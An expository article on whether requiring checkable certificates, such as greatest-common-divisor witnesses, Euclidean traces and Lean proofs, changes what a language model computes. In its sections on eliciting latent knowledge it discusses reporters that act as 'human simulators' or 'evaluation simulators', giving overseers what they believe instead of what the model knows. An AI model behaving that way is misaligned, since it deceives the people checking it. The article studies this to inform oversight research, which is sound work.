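# Does requiring checkable justifications change what a model computes?

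## What a machine-checked certificate shows

A certificate is output that establishes that an answer is right if a program, called the checker, accepts it. A proof in a formal language such as Lean is a certificate, and so is a pair of numbers that satisfies a certain equation. Developers can train a language model to attach a certificate to every answer, so that anyone can run the checker instead of taking the answer on trust. It is less clear whether this training changes how the model arrives at its answers or only adds the separate skill of writing certificates.

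### A certificate for one small answer

The greatest common divisor of 240 and 46, the largest whole number that divides both, is 2. The pair (−9, 47) is a certificate for this answer, because

−9 × 240 + 47 × 46 = −2160 + 2162 = 2.

The checker receives the two inputs, 240 and 46, the answer 2, and the pair −9 and 47. It tests whether 2 divides both inputs and whether −9 × 240 + 47 × 46 = 2. If the first test passes, 2 is a common divisor, and if the equation holds, there is no larger one. Any number that divides both 240 and 46 also divides −9 × 240 and 47 × 46, and therefore their sum, which is 2, so it cannot be larger than 2.

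Both tests are necessary. The pair (−27, 141) satisfies the equation for the wrong answer 6, since −6480 + 6486 = 6, but 6 does not divide 46. The wrong answer 1 divides both inputs, but no pair of whole numbers satisfies the equation for 1, because any sum of multiples of 240 and 46 is even. Every wrong answer fails at least one of the tests, whatever pair comes with it.

A checker is sound if it never accepts a certificate for a wrong answer, or does so only with a small, known probability. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to write greatest common divisors followed by pairs of this kind. Their soundness condition covers every possible prover, meaning anything that might have written the certificate. If the answer is wrong, the checker accepts with probability at most *s*, which is 0 for the test above.

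The idea is older than language models. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013), in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, use the same greatest-common-divisor check to introduce certifying algorithms, which compute a certificate along with each output. Checkers appeal to programmers because they are short. In LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms, the description and code of one graph-matching algorithm take up 15 pages, while its checker fits on one. Even so, when Alkassar and colleagues set out to verify that checker formally, they found that it left out a necessary test. They also remark that users need not care how the output and its certificate were produced. This is convenient for a user who only wants the right number, but it means that a researcher can learn little about the method from the fact that the checker accepted the output.

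The pair (14, −73) also passes, since 3360 − 3358 = 2. So do infinitely many others, because adding 23 to the first number and subtracting 120 from the second leaves the sum unchanged (23 × 240 and 120 × 46 are both 5520). A reader also can't tell from a pair how its author found it. The textbook method, an extension of Euclid's algorithm, yields (−9, 47), but so does trying 1, 2, 3 and so on as the multiplier of 46 until the product is 2 more than a multiple of 240, which first happens at 47. The same search on the multiplier of 240 stops at 14 and gives (14, −73).

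### Witness and trace

The pair is a witness, a certificate that establishes the answer without recording how anyone found it. A trace is a written list of the steps of a procedure, each of which a program can check against the procedure's rules. Euclid's algorithm divides the larger number by the smaller, then divides the smaller number by the remainder, and continues in this way until the remainder is 0:

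- 240 = 5 × 46 + 10
- 46 = 4 × 10 + 6
- 10 = 1 × 6 + 4
- 6 = 1 × 4 + 2
- 4 = 2 × 2 + 0

The answer is 2, the last remainder before 0. A checker for this trace tests that the arithmetic on each line is correct, that each remainder is smaller than the divisor, and that each line takes its numbers from the line above. A trace that passes also proves the answer, because any number that divides 240 and 46 also divides 10, any number that divides 46 and 10 also divides 240, and the same holds for every later line.

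Each division has only one quotient and one remainder, so 240 and 46 have exactly one Euclidean trace, though they have infinitely many witnesses. Although the trace looks much more like a record of work than a witness does, a program that took the 2 from a stored table, and then did the five divisions only to have something to print, would produce these same five lines.

It is easy, then, to run together three different claims about an answer that comes with its working:

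- the answer is right;
- the written steps are valid;
- the model got the answer by those steps.

The answer can be right even when a step is invalid. Suppose a model computing the greatest common divisor of 240 and 46 begins with 240 = 5 × 46 + 12, which is false, and continues 46 = 3 × 12 + 10, 12 = 1 × 10 + 2, 10 = 5 × 2 + 0. It ends on 2, which is the right answer. A witness shows that the answer is right but contains no steps. From the text alone, a program can check whether the answer is right and whether the steps are valid. It can't check whether the model used those steps to get the answer, because that depends on what happened inside the model, and the text could be identical either way.

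### Lean and its kernel

The certificates in many of the experiments are much longer than a pair of integers. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as a mathematical proof checked exhaustively, in practice by software, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is one such piece of software. It is a programming language in which a person or a model writes both a statement and its proof as code. Instead of spelling out every logical step, authors usually write tactics, which are short commands that tell Lean to, for example, simplify or evaluate an expression. Each tactic generates a proof term, a fully explicit proof in Lean's core logic, and a small program called the kernel checks that term. By Lean's own description, the kernel does nothing else, and a bug in a tactic does not threaten soundness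 because the kernel must still accept the term the tactic generated.

The claim about 240 and 46 takes one line of Lean. One proof has Lean evaluate the divisor directly, and another uses (−9, 47) and the argument about d. The kernel would accept either. According to *Propositions* in The Lean Language Reference, any two proofs of the same proposition are completely interchangeable, so Lean does not distinguish between these two even when both are written out in full.

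The kernel checks a proof of the formal statement, which may differ from the statement the author had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and the two lines don't exclude it, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. The false statement still compiles, although no proof of it will. The post also looks at the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed it did. For one paper, on a conjecture open since 1960, the main theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. In such a case, every step may be valid while the paper's main result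 remains unchecked.

The kernel is itself a program, and in July 2026 it had a bug that let it accept an invalid proof. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for generating number sequences. The proof exploited a missing check in the kernel, and an older version of the main independent checker also accepted it because of an unrelated bug. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report. By October, Lean came with four additional kernels, one of which has a formal proof of consistency, and a single command rechecks a development with all of them (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

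The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones. It recommends comparator, a tool that rechecks the proof and compares the theorem it proves with a statement that a trusted person wrote beforehand. With these precautions, Lean comes close to a sound checker for the statement as written, but they don't show how the model found the proof.

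### Where the answer may have come from

Suppose a model has printed the answer 2 and a certificate that passes. There are three possibilities for what went on inside it.

In a *certificate-driven answer*, the model works out the answer by writing the certificate. It prints the five divisions, and by the last line it can take the 2 from the line above. If someone stopped the model halfway and altered a remainder, the final answer should change accordingly. A model writes from left to right, so an answer that it prints before the certificate cannot depend on the printed certificate. The models of Amit and colleagues print the divisor first and the pair afterwards, so their answers cannot be certificate-driven. A model that prints the divisions first may still have computed the 2 before it began writing, so that order alone does not show that the answer is certificate-driven.

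With a *common source*, one internal computation produces both the answer and the certificate. The extended form of Euclid's algorithm shows how this could happen. It keeps track, for each remainder, of how to build it from the two inputs:

- 10 = 1 × 240 − 5 × 46
- 6 = −4 × 240 + 21 × 46
- 4 = 5 × 240 − 26 × 46
- 2 = −9 × 240 + 47 × 46

The last line of the calculation gives both the 2 and the pair (−9, 47). A model that did something like this internally could print them in either order. The printed pair would not have caused the answer, but both would come from the same calculation, so an error there would tend to make both wrong.

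With a *separate channel*, the answer and the certificate come from different internal computations, learned together in training. The model might get the 2 by a shortcut: 46 is 2 × 23, 240 is even, and 23 does not go into 240. Another part of the network, which has learned from many examples what accepted pairs look like, then supplies −9 and 47. The certificate is valid and the answer is right. The model has learned to produce certificates, but it still finds divisors as it would have without the requirement.

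A real model might do both, using the shortcut on easy inputs and its written divisions on hard ones. An experiment on only one kind of input would then be misleading about the other.

### Looking inside the model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or other symbols. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the list at every position, using the lists at that position and at earlier ones. The intermediate numbers are called activations. The model uses the activations at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, stopping when it picks a token that marks the end. The 2, the minus sign and the 9 therefore each come from a separate pass through the layers.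 An intermediate result from an early pass can reach a later one either through the printed text or through activations that are never printed. A certificate-driven answer uses the printed text. A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its answer, whether or not a program can check it.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some fact from a model's activations. They might run a model on thousands of pairs of numbers, record the activations at the end of each question, before the model has printed anything, and train a probe to predict the greatest common divisor from them. If the probe does well on pairs it has not seen, the answer could already be read from the activations, which is only moderate evidence against the idea that the model finds the answer by writing the certificate. The two inputs determine the answer, so a powerful enough classifier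 could compute it without the model having done so. Researchers keep probes simple for this reason. The activations can also contain information that the model doesn't use.

Steering and patching test whether a model uses the information in its activations. In steering, researchers add a vector to the activations as the model runs and see how the output changes. The vector might point from typical activations for "the answer is 2" towards those for "the answer is 3". In patching, they measure a component's causal effect by replacing its activation, such as a layer's output at one position, with its value on a different input. Suppose they patch the run on 240 and 46 with an activation from a run on 240 and 45, whose greatest common divisor is 15. If the model now prints 15 but still follows it with (−9, 47), the component affects the answer but not the certificate, as one would expect if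 the two came from separate channels. If it prints 15 and (1, −5), the correct pair for 240 and 45, a common source is more plausible, but a careful experiment would also have to rule out that the component only carries the input 45 and that the mechanism writing the certificate uses the 15 already printed.

### The word "faithful"

Papers in this area use "faithful" for three different properties. Some use it to mean that two outputs give the same final answer, as when a worked solution in English and a computer program both arrive at 2. This is called *answer match* below. Others use it to mean that a formal proof follows an informal argument step by step, called *argument match* below. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use the word this way in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, requiring each formal step to correspond to a particular sentence of the original, in the same order and from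 the same assumptions. They give three Lean proofs of Euclid's proposition that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. One follows Euclid's argument by contradiction line by line and another uses a mirror image of the triangle instead, but Lean treats them as interchangeable.

In research on what models compute, a justification is faithful if it matches the internal computation that produced the answer, and "faithful" has only this meaning from here on. A justification can have some of the three properties without the others, which causes confusion. For example, a model could translate Euclid's argument into Lean sentence by sentence, with full argument match, after deciding that the proposition was true in an entirely different way.

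## What checking and training can force, in theory

A developer can use a checker to filter a finished model's outputs, which leaves the model unchanged, or to choose which outputs to reward in training. Training changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it computes. Theory gives some idea of when training should change how the model computes its answer, and when the model can satisfy the checker without that change.

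### Soundness covers every prover

The soundness condition of Amit and colleagues covers even provers that have unlimited computing power and know exactly how the checker works. The checker can only send queries to a prover and read the replies, so if two models produce the same text with the same probabilities, it accepts them equally often, however different they are internally.

Acceptance therefore shows almost nothing about the method except that it isn't pure luck. Random pairs of numbers hardly ever satisfy 240x + 46y = 2, so a model whose pairs nearly always pass must have some way of finding them.

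Lean's logic goes further and treats any two proofs of the same proposition as interchangeable, a rule called proof irrelevance. A one-line example in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024) proves h1 = h2 for any two proofs h1 and h2 of any proposition, using the command for things that are equal by definition. For example, one proof that 240x + 46y = 2 has an integer solution supplies (−9, 47) and another supplies (14, −73), and in Lean these two proofs are equal. According to Lean's reference manual, compiled programs contain no proofs, and with narrow exceptions a program cannot extract data from one. A program that receives the existence proof therefore cannot determine which pair the proof used.

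The rule covers only propositions. Lean's *Test "tutorial/105_proofIrrelevanceBad"*, from a public set of tests for kernels, tries to apply it to data, and a correct kernel must reject the attempt. The values (−9, 47) and (14, −73) remain different as pairs of numbers. A developer who wants to know which witness a model found should therefore ask for it as data. People can also compare the source code of two proofs, as Mao and colleagues do for Euclid.

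### The order of the answer and the certificate

Let q be the question, a the answer and c the certificate. The probability that a model prints a and c together can take either of two forms:

p(a, c | q) = p(a | q) × p(c | q, a)

p(a, c | q) = p(c | q) × p(a | q, c)

Both equations hold for every model because they are rules of probability. The printing order determines which right-hand side the model works through, token by token.

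If the answer comes first, the model picks it using p(a | q), before any of the certificate exists. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of what this standard architecture for language models can compute, describes the mask that enforces this order. Attention lets each position in the text collect information from other positions, each with a certain weight. In models that generate text, the mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. The certificate therefore has no influence on an answer that comes before it.

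The requirement can still affect such an answer through training. A model that learns from worked examples adjusts its weights to increase

log p(a, c | q) = log p(a | q) + log p(c | q, a).

If the model used separate weights for the two terms, training on the second could not change the first. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so learning to write certificates may change how it answers, for better or worse. It may also change how the model reads the question. The model writes the certificate using activations from the question's positions, and training adjusts those activations to make them more useful later. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, note in passing that this happens constantly in ordinary transformers. The model also uses these activations to write the answer, so it could come to do silent work on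 the certificate while reading the question and then use that work for the answer as well. That work would be a common source.

Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own outputs and rewards each accepted certificate. If r(a) is the chance that the model follows answer a with an accepted certificate, the expected reward is the sum of p(a | q) × r(a) over all answers, and training shifts probability towards answers with a high r(a). When a question has only one right answer, as with greatest common divisors, this favours the same answer as a reward for correctness would. A request for a large prime number has many right answers, and some primes are much easier to certify than others, such as those where subtracting 1 leaves a number with only small prime factors. Training on accepted certificates should make the model favour these primes, even though the certificate's text comes after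 the prime and so cannot influence it.

A filter can produce the same shift without any training. If a service discards every output that fails the check, an answer's share of the released outputs is proportional to the probability that the model gives it, p(a | q), times the probability that it passes, r(a). With a sound checker, nearly all the released answers are right, even if the model is mediocre. Better results after a checker is added are therefore not evidence that the model has a new method.

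If the certificate comes first, the answer can depend on it but doesn't have to. If it doesn't, p(a | q, c) equals p(a | q). For example, a model that has printed (−9, 47) could compute the answer, 2, from that pair as −9 × 240 + 47 × 46, or it could get it from the factors of 46.

### Which route a reward favours

Suppose a model could find its answers by either of two routes (the numbers here are invented). Route A is right 99% of the time but yields a certificate for only 60% of its right answers. Route B is right 95% of the time and always yields a certificate when it is right.

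| What the model does | Right answers | Right answers with an accepted certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0.99 | 0.99 × 0.60 = 0.594 |
| Route B | 0.95 | 0.95 × 1.00 = 0.95 |
| Route A plus a separate certificate-finder that succeeds 96% of the time | 0.99 | 0.99 × 0.96 ≈ 0.95 |

A reward for right answers favours route A, by 0.99 to 0.95. A reward for accepted certificates favours route B, by 0.95 to 0.594. If certificates count for a share w of the reward and right answers for the rest, A earns 0.99 − 0.396w and B earns 0.95, so B overtakes A once w exceeds about 0.10. So far this looks like a case where the requirement changes the model's method.

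In the last row, the model still finds its answers by route A, but it also learns to find certificates for them, and it earns almost exactly what route B earns. Route A earns more than route B only if the certificate-finder succeeds more than about 96% of the time. The route the model takes depends on the requirement and also on how many weights and how much computation and training the separate certificate-finder needs.

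The extra work of finding a certificate once the answer is known varies a lot between problems. For 240 and 46, a model that already knows the greatest common divisor is 2 needs to try at most 120 multipliers of 46 to complete the pair. For numbers with hundreds of digits, that search would take far too long, and the model would need something like the extended form of Euclid's algorithm. That algorithm also produces the divisor, so a model that has it gains little from keeping a separate shortcut for the answer. With factoring, a computer can quickly show that a 600-digit number is not prime without finding a factor, but finding one may be infeasible, so the quick test doesn't help if the certificate has to be a factor.

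### The direct translator and the human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described a problem of the same form some years earlier in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an AI safety report for the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show. To do this well, it must track facts that the camera can miss, such as a thief tampering with the lens. The developers train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault, but they can train it only on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence.

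The reporter could perform perfectly in training in two ways. A *direct translator* looks up what the predictor has worked out and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* takes the predicted video and works out what a person would believe after watching it. Since people judge all the training cases correctly, the two give the same answers and have the same training loss, the score that training tries to reduce. Their answers differ when a thief fakes the video perfectly, because the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. A certificate that draws on the computation behind the answer resembles the direct translator, while a separate channel that supplies whatever the checker will accept resembles the human simulator.

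Christiano and colleagues look for a training penalty that would fall more heavily on the human simulator than on the translator. A penalty on complexity does this only if the predictor is not too large. The simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary, but that dictionary grows with the predictor and eventually becomes more complex than the simulator. They have more hope for a penalty on computation time, because the translator can re-use the inference that the predictor has already done, while the simulator has to start again from the video. Even this fails if the training questions take little human reasoning, and they leave open whether a dataset of harder questions could give the translator a lasting advantage. The same reasoning applies to certificates. A common source does the computation once, while a separate channel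 repeats much of it, but this difference matters only if there is a lot of computation to do.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe another proposal, which is to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to changes in the predictor's internal state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses this state as a random seed to pick one of the scenarios a person would consider possible. Its answers depend on the predictor's state but do not report what is in it. Experiments on certificates are open to the same objection, because a certificate that changes when researchers disturb the activations behind the answer may still not describe what those activations compute.

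Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a version of the original worry. They replace the human simulator with an *evaluation simulator*, which gives whatever answer the evaluator believes to be true, whether the evaluator is a person or some other mechanism. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some on other inputs, and the training method has no preference among models that perform optimally in training, the method may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest model. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training, and the model can learn their pattern, every model that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator. For the error-free case, the theorem shows only that training can produce an evaluation simulator, not how likely this is. A training method could also avoid that outcome by preferring one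 kind of optimal model, for example through a penalty that depends on the model's internals.

A sound checker never accepts a wrong answer, during training or afterwards, so Friedl and colleagues' conditions do not hold for the correctness of answers. They may hold in prover-verifier games, where the checker is itself a trained model and can be wrong. Checking is less able to determine the model's method. In the vault example, the two reporters eventually give different answers, and someone who later opens the door can see which was right. But two models that reach the same accepted outputs by different methods may agree on every input, in which case no amount of checking can distinguish them.

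A LessWrong comment on *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge (Burns, Ye, et al)* disputes a premise of such arguments, that training simply selects whichever model would earn the most reward. The commenter argues that each reward strengthens the particular circuits that led to it, so a model could learn to report dishonestly under a perfect judge or honestly under an imperfect one. For the invented example above, this would mean that the totals matter less than what the model does when training begins. A model that already answers by route A earns a reward whenever a half-formed certificate-finder happens to succeed. Each success strengthens the combination of route A and the certificate-finder, and the model may never try route B.

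### How much a model can work out before it writes

An answer that does not come from the written certificate has to come from the activations, where a transformer can do only limited computation because each pass goes through a fixed number of layers. The model can do many operations in parallel within a layer, but a computation in which each step needs the result of the previous one soon runs out of layers. The model can then continue only by writing out an intermediate result and reading it back on the next pass.

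Kolaitis and Sengupta give the precise results. A circuit in their sense is a network of simple gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable (polynomial) size can solve, using "and", "or", "not" and "majority" gates with any number of inputs. For n tokens of input:

- Without a chain of thought, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰. This assumes that the precision of its numbers grows no faster than log n.
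- With about log n written tokens, it still can't leave TC⁰.
- With a number of written tokens that is polynomial in n, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The proof uses a slightly idealised form of attention.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), the source of some of these results, also found in experiments that a chain of thought helps transformers with few layers on such problems. A standard example is deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. *Let Me Think!* (2025) argues from the TC⁰ result that a fixed-depth transformer probably cannot do this without a chain of thought.

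*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites two findings from 2021 that add evidence from large models. A 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of a set of school maths problems when trained to write out its steps, and 5.2% when trained to give only the answer. Codex, a code-writing model, became two to three times less likely to succeed with each operation added to a chain of text manipulations.

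*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) estimates the limit for particular models by calculating an upper bound on the longest chain of basic operations a model can carry out without passing through something a person could read. Adding or multiplying two numbers counts as one operation, and summing n numbers counts as about log₂ n, because the additions can run in parallel as a tree. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the longest chain is at most 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T operations for a text of T tokens, or 11,662 at the model's maximum length.

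With a budget of this size, a model might do the five short divisions for 240 and 46 without writing them down. Two numbers of a hundred digits each can require several hundred long divisions, each of which needs the result of the one before. A model using Euclid's algorithm on such numbers much more plausibly has to write as it goes. This is a reason to prefer a trace to a witness, because each line of a trace stores a result that the next line can use. A witness stores no intermediate results, so a model that must print only a witness has to find it without writing any steps.

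The argument assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. The theorems also concern inputs of unlimited length and what some choice of weights could compute, and Kolaitis and Sengupta call linking them to real trained models a central challenge. A little extra depth can also replace written steps. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a transformer whose number of layers grows with log n can solve the path problem, while log n written tokens would leave a fixed-depth transformer in TC⁰.

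How much a model can compute silently also depends on its architecture. Some experimental models pass activations instead of tokens from one step to the next, so their silent computation can grow with the length of their reasoning. DiffusionGemma refines a stretch of text over several rounds. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), the upper bound on its depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people cannot interpret what it passes between rounds, but only 1.1 times if they can. For ordinary transformers, Sheffield and colleagues find that depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown little in recent years. They cite OpenAI's chief scientist, who put the depth of the company's present frontier models, including Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

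Finally, even if a model has to write out intermediate steps to solve a problem, those steps need not be in the certificate. The model could solve the problem in an unchecked chain of thought and write the certificate afterwards. Limited depth makes the answer likely to depend on the certificate only if the computation is too long to do without writing out steps, and the certificate is a trace that comes before the answer and is the only text the model can use for that computation.

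### When the logic leaves no alternative

A developer might also try to prevent shortcuts by choosing problems that can be solved in only one way. Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026) study logic problems of this kind in *Certify What You Plant*. The usual way to make a problem of depth 5 is to write a five-step proof and present its premises as the problem. This guarantees that five steps are enough, but not that all five are necessary. Juran and colleagues call a step mandatory if every proof under a fixed set of rules contains it.

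Suppose the premises are a, a → b, b → c, c → d, d → e and e → f, and the goal is to prove f. If the only rule is to infer Y from X and X → Y, all five steps are mandatory. If a second rule combines X → Y and Y → Z into X → Z, there are 42 minimal proofs and no step is mandatory. Depth-5 problems in FLD×2, a popular dataset, have about two mandatory steps on average, while those in another dataset, ProofWriter, have 4.7. Juran and colleagues also construct problems of up to 60 steps in which every step is mandatory, and include a certificate of this with each problem.

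Even so, whether a step is mandatory depends on the rules. Adding a rule can make a mandatory step avoidable, but never the reverse. A neural network uses the regularities it learned in training, including some that aren't valid rules of logic. In ProofWriter, 96% of the test statements that contradict the premises contain a negation, compared with 7% of those that follow from them. A program can skip every mandatory step and still get 94.5% of these cases right, weighting both kinds equally, by answering "contradiction" whenever a statement contains a negation.

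The training experiments in *Certify What You Plant* support the same conclusion. The models learned to predict the label (entailment, contradiction or neither) without writing a proof. Juran and colleagues compared training problems of equal planted depth averaging either 2.5 or 5.8 mandatory steps. After balancing the negations, they found no reliable difference across fourteen training runs in how well the models told entailment from contradiction. When they removed a premise that every proof needs, models still answered that the conclusion followed.

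Other results suggest that mandatory steps do matter to some models. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 89% on problems with one to three mandatory steps to 10% on those with thirteen or more, and longer problems alone don't explain the drop. We would expect this if the model tries to take the steps and loses track. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved every problem, so we can't tell from its scores how it solved them.

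### What the three possibilities predict

Neither the checker's verdict nor the training reward establishes how a model gets its answers, so researchers have to examine its internals or intervene on it. Their predictions will differ depending on whether the model derives its answer from the certificate, derives both from a common source, or produces the two through separate channels.

| Experiment | Certificate-driven answer | Common source | Separate channel |
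|---|---|---|---|
| Probe the activations before the model prints anything | On hard inputs the answer is not yet readable and appears only as the certificate grows | The answer and the main contents of the certificate are both readable | The answer is readable, but the certificate's contents are absent or sit in components that play no part in the answer |
| Steer or patch the activations early on | The answer changes only if the written certificate changes first | The answer and the certificate change together and still fit each other | One changes and the other does not |
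| Edit the certificate before the model prints the answer | The answer follows the edit | The answer stays the same | The answer stays the same |

Editing the certificate is the most direct way to test whether it drives the answer, but edits cannot distinguish a common source from a separate channel, and they are useless if the answer comes before the certificate. A model that worked out the 2 silently may still copy its final answer from the certificate's last line, so that changing this line changes the answer. Changing a remainder halfway through is more informative, because it shows whether the model carries the new value through the remaining divisions.

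Steering can show whether the certificate shares a source with the answer or comes through a separate channel, provided the certificate does not change merely because the model has read its own changed answer. To rule this out, researchers can steer the model towards 3, force it to print the original answer of 2, and see whether the certificate still shifts towards 3.

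## Models trained to answer and to prove the answer

Greatest common divisors are a good test case for whether requiring a proof changes a model's method, because researchers have trained small transformers to find them both with and without one. Amit and colleagues trained theirs to print the divisor and then a pair of numbers that proves it. Charton had already trained similar models to print only the divisor, and worked out from their mistakes how they found it (*Learning the greatest common divisor*, 2023).

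### Self-proving models

Amit and colleagues' self-proving models have 6.3 million parameters in 8 layers, which is tiny for a language model, and are trained only on this task. The inputs are two numbers from 1 to 10,000, drawn so that numbers below 10 come up as often as numbers from 1,000 up. All numbers are written in base 210, where each digit ranges from 0 to 209, so 240 has two digits, 1 and 30 (240 = 1 × 210 + 30), and 46 has one. Given 240 and 46, the model should print 2, then −9 and 47.

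Amit and colleagues tried three ways of teaching a model to prove its answers. In transcript learning, an ordinary program runs the extended Euclidean algorithm and writes out complete examples, which the model learns to predict token by token. The examples contain only the pair that this algorithm finds. Annotated transcript learning adds some of the algorithm's intermediate steps between the divisor and the pair. The model learns to print these too, and a simple program removes them before passing the output to the checker.

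In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own divisor and pair, and training changes the weights only if the checker accepts this output. Each change makes every token of that output more likely, including the divisor. A model that never gets a proof accepted would learn nothing this way, so Amit and colleagues started from a transcript-trained model that could already prove some of its answers, though fewer than half.

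| Training | Right answers | Right answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Divisors only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then reinforcement | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated transcripts | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The test for proofs used 1,000 pairs of numbers that were not in the training data, so the small differences in right answers among the last three rows could easily be due to chance. The drop of about one point from the first row is probably real, but it is only about ten answers. Reinforcement was by far the slowest method, taking four million training steps and more than a month on one graphics processor, while an annotated model took 100,000 steps and about 75 minutes. In the lecture *Self-Proving Models*, Paradise (2026) says that the training of Tülu 3, a language model from late 2024, implements the same method, but adds that the verifiers in such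 work have rarely been provably sound.

About 39% of the transcript-trained model's correct answers came without an accepted proof. If the model always found the divisor by internally running the extended form of Euclid's algorithm, it would also have the pair needed for the proof, and we would expect it to print the pair correctly more often. This is evidence that the answer and the proof don't come from the same computation on those inputs, but it isn't conclusive. The model might run the plain form of the algorithm, which gives the divisor without the pair, or it might have the pair in its activations but get a digit wrong when writing it.

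Amit and colleagues also prove a theorem about transcript learning. Let C be the largest number of tokens in a proof, B₁ a bound on the size of some set of weights that does the task well, and B₂ a bound on how quickly the model's outputs can change as its weights change. Then a model needs at most about

N = 4 × C² × B₁² × B₂² / ε²

training steps before it can be expected to prove a share 1 − ε of its answers. Short certificates are therefore easier to learn, since halving C cuts the bound to a quarter. The proof assumes that the rate at which the model reproduces the example transcripts is a concave function of its weights, which is not true of neural networks in general. It also measures success entirely by the text, so it would hold equally for a model with a common source and for one with separate channels.

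### What the written steps change

A full annotation for 240 and 46 contains the following numbers. Each row gives a remainder, the corresponding multiplier of 240, and the quotient for the next division.

| Remainder | Multiplier of 240 | Quotient |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 1 | 5 |
| 46 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | −4 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 |

The model can compute the first number of the proof from the last two rows, as −4 − 1 × 5 = −9. Without the table, it has to do all of this in its activations.

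Amit and colleagues cut the annotation off after a fixed number of steps, T, and found that raising T led to more accepted proofs. They also considered a model that learns only to carry out the algorithm in writing, one row at a time. Such a model could prove its answer only when the inputs need at most T steps. With T = 3, it would have only the rows for 240, 46 and 10, and would fail on this example because the algorithm needs two more. For every value of T, the trained models proved more answers than such a model could. They must therefore do some of the work without writing it out, whether by finishing Euclid's algorithm in their activations or in some other way.

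The annotation comes after the divisor. Training on it barely changed the share of right answers, but many more of them came with a proof. Without annotation, the model evidently had trouble finding the pair. The annotated model works out the pair in writing, after it has found and printed the divisor by some shorter route. This looks more like separate channels for the answer and the proof than a single one, though the model could still have run part of the algorithm silently before it answered.

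### What models learn from divisors alone

Charton trained 4-layer transformers to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to a million. In base 10, a model was right for 84.7% of random pairs, but it correctly predicted only 13 of the divisors from 1 to 100. These were the products, up to 100, of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 with 1, 5 or 25. When the right answer was not on this list, the model gave the largest number on the list that divides both inputs. For example, it gave 1 when the right answer was 7, 2 when it was 14, and 5 when it was 15. This short list covers most random pairs because small greatest common divisors are common. The probability that two random numbers have greatest common divisor k is about 6/(π²k²), which is about 61% for k = 1.

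The list depends on the number base because the last digits of a number show whether it is divisible by the base's factors. In base 10, the last digit shows whether a number is even, but not whether it is divisible by 3. Base 420, which has the prime factors 2, 3, 5 and 7, gave 38 correct divisors, and base 31 gave only 2. Making the model bigger hardly helped. In base 30, a model with fewer than 300,000 parameters scored 93.3%, and one with 714 million scored 93.4%.

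With long training, some models that used large bases also learned small primes that do not divide the base. One model in base 1000 seemed to have stopped improving for about 100 rounds of training, and then its accuracy on pairs with greatest common divisor 3 jumped from 0.2% to 93% within five rounds. It later learned multiples of 3. Training on more small numbers and more large divisors raised the total to as many as 91 of the first 100 divisors. Charton describes the method as a sieve, in which the model learns one prime or prime power at a time, and notes that it is unrelated to Euclid's algorithm. He inferred this from inputs and outputs, without examining the weights.

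In base 210, a sieve can find the greatest common divisor of 240 and 46 from their last digits, 30 and 46. Both are even, and 46 is not divisible by 4, 3, 5 or 7, so the answer is 2. The last digits don't determine the certificate, however. The number 450 also ends in the digit 30 in base 210, and its greatest common divisor with 46 is also 2, but Euclid's algorithm gives the pair (9, −88) instead of (−9, 47). A model that looked only at last digits could not tell which pair to give. To learn to write proofs, the model must therefore compute something more than the sieve does, but it can do this for the pair and still use the sieve to find the divisor.

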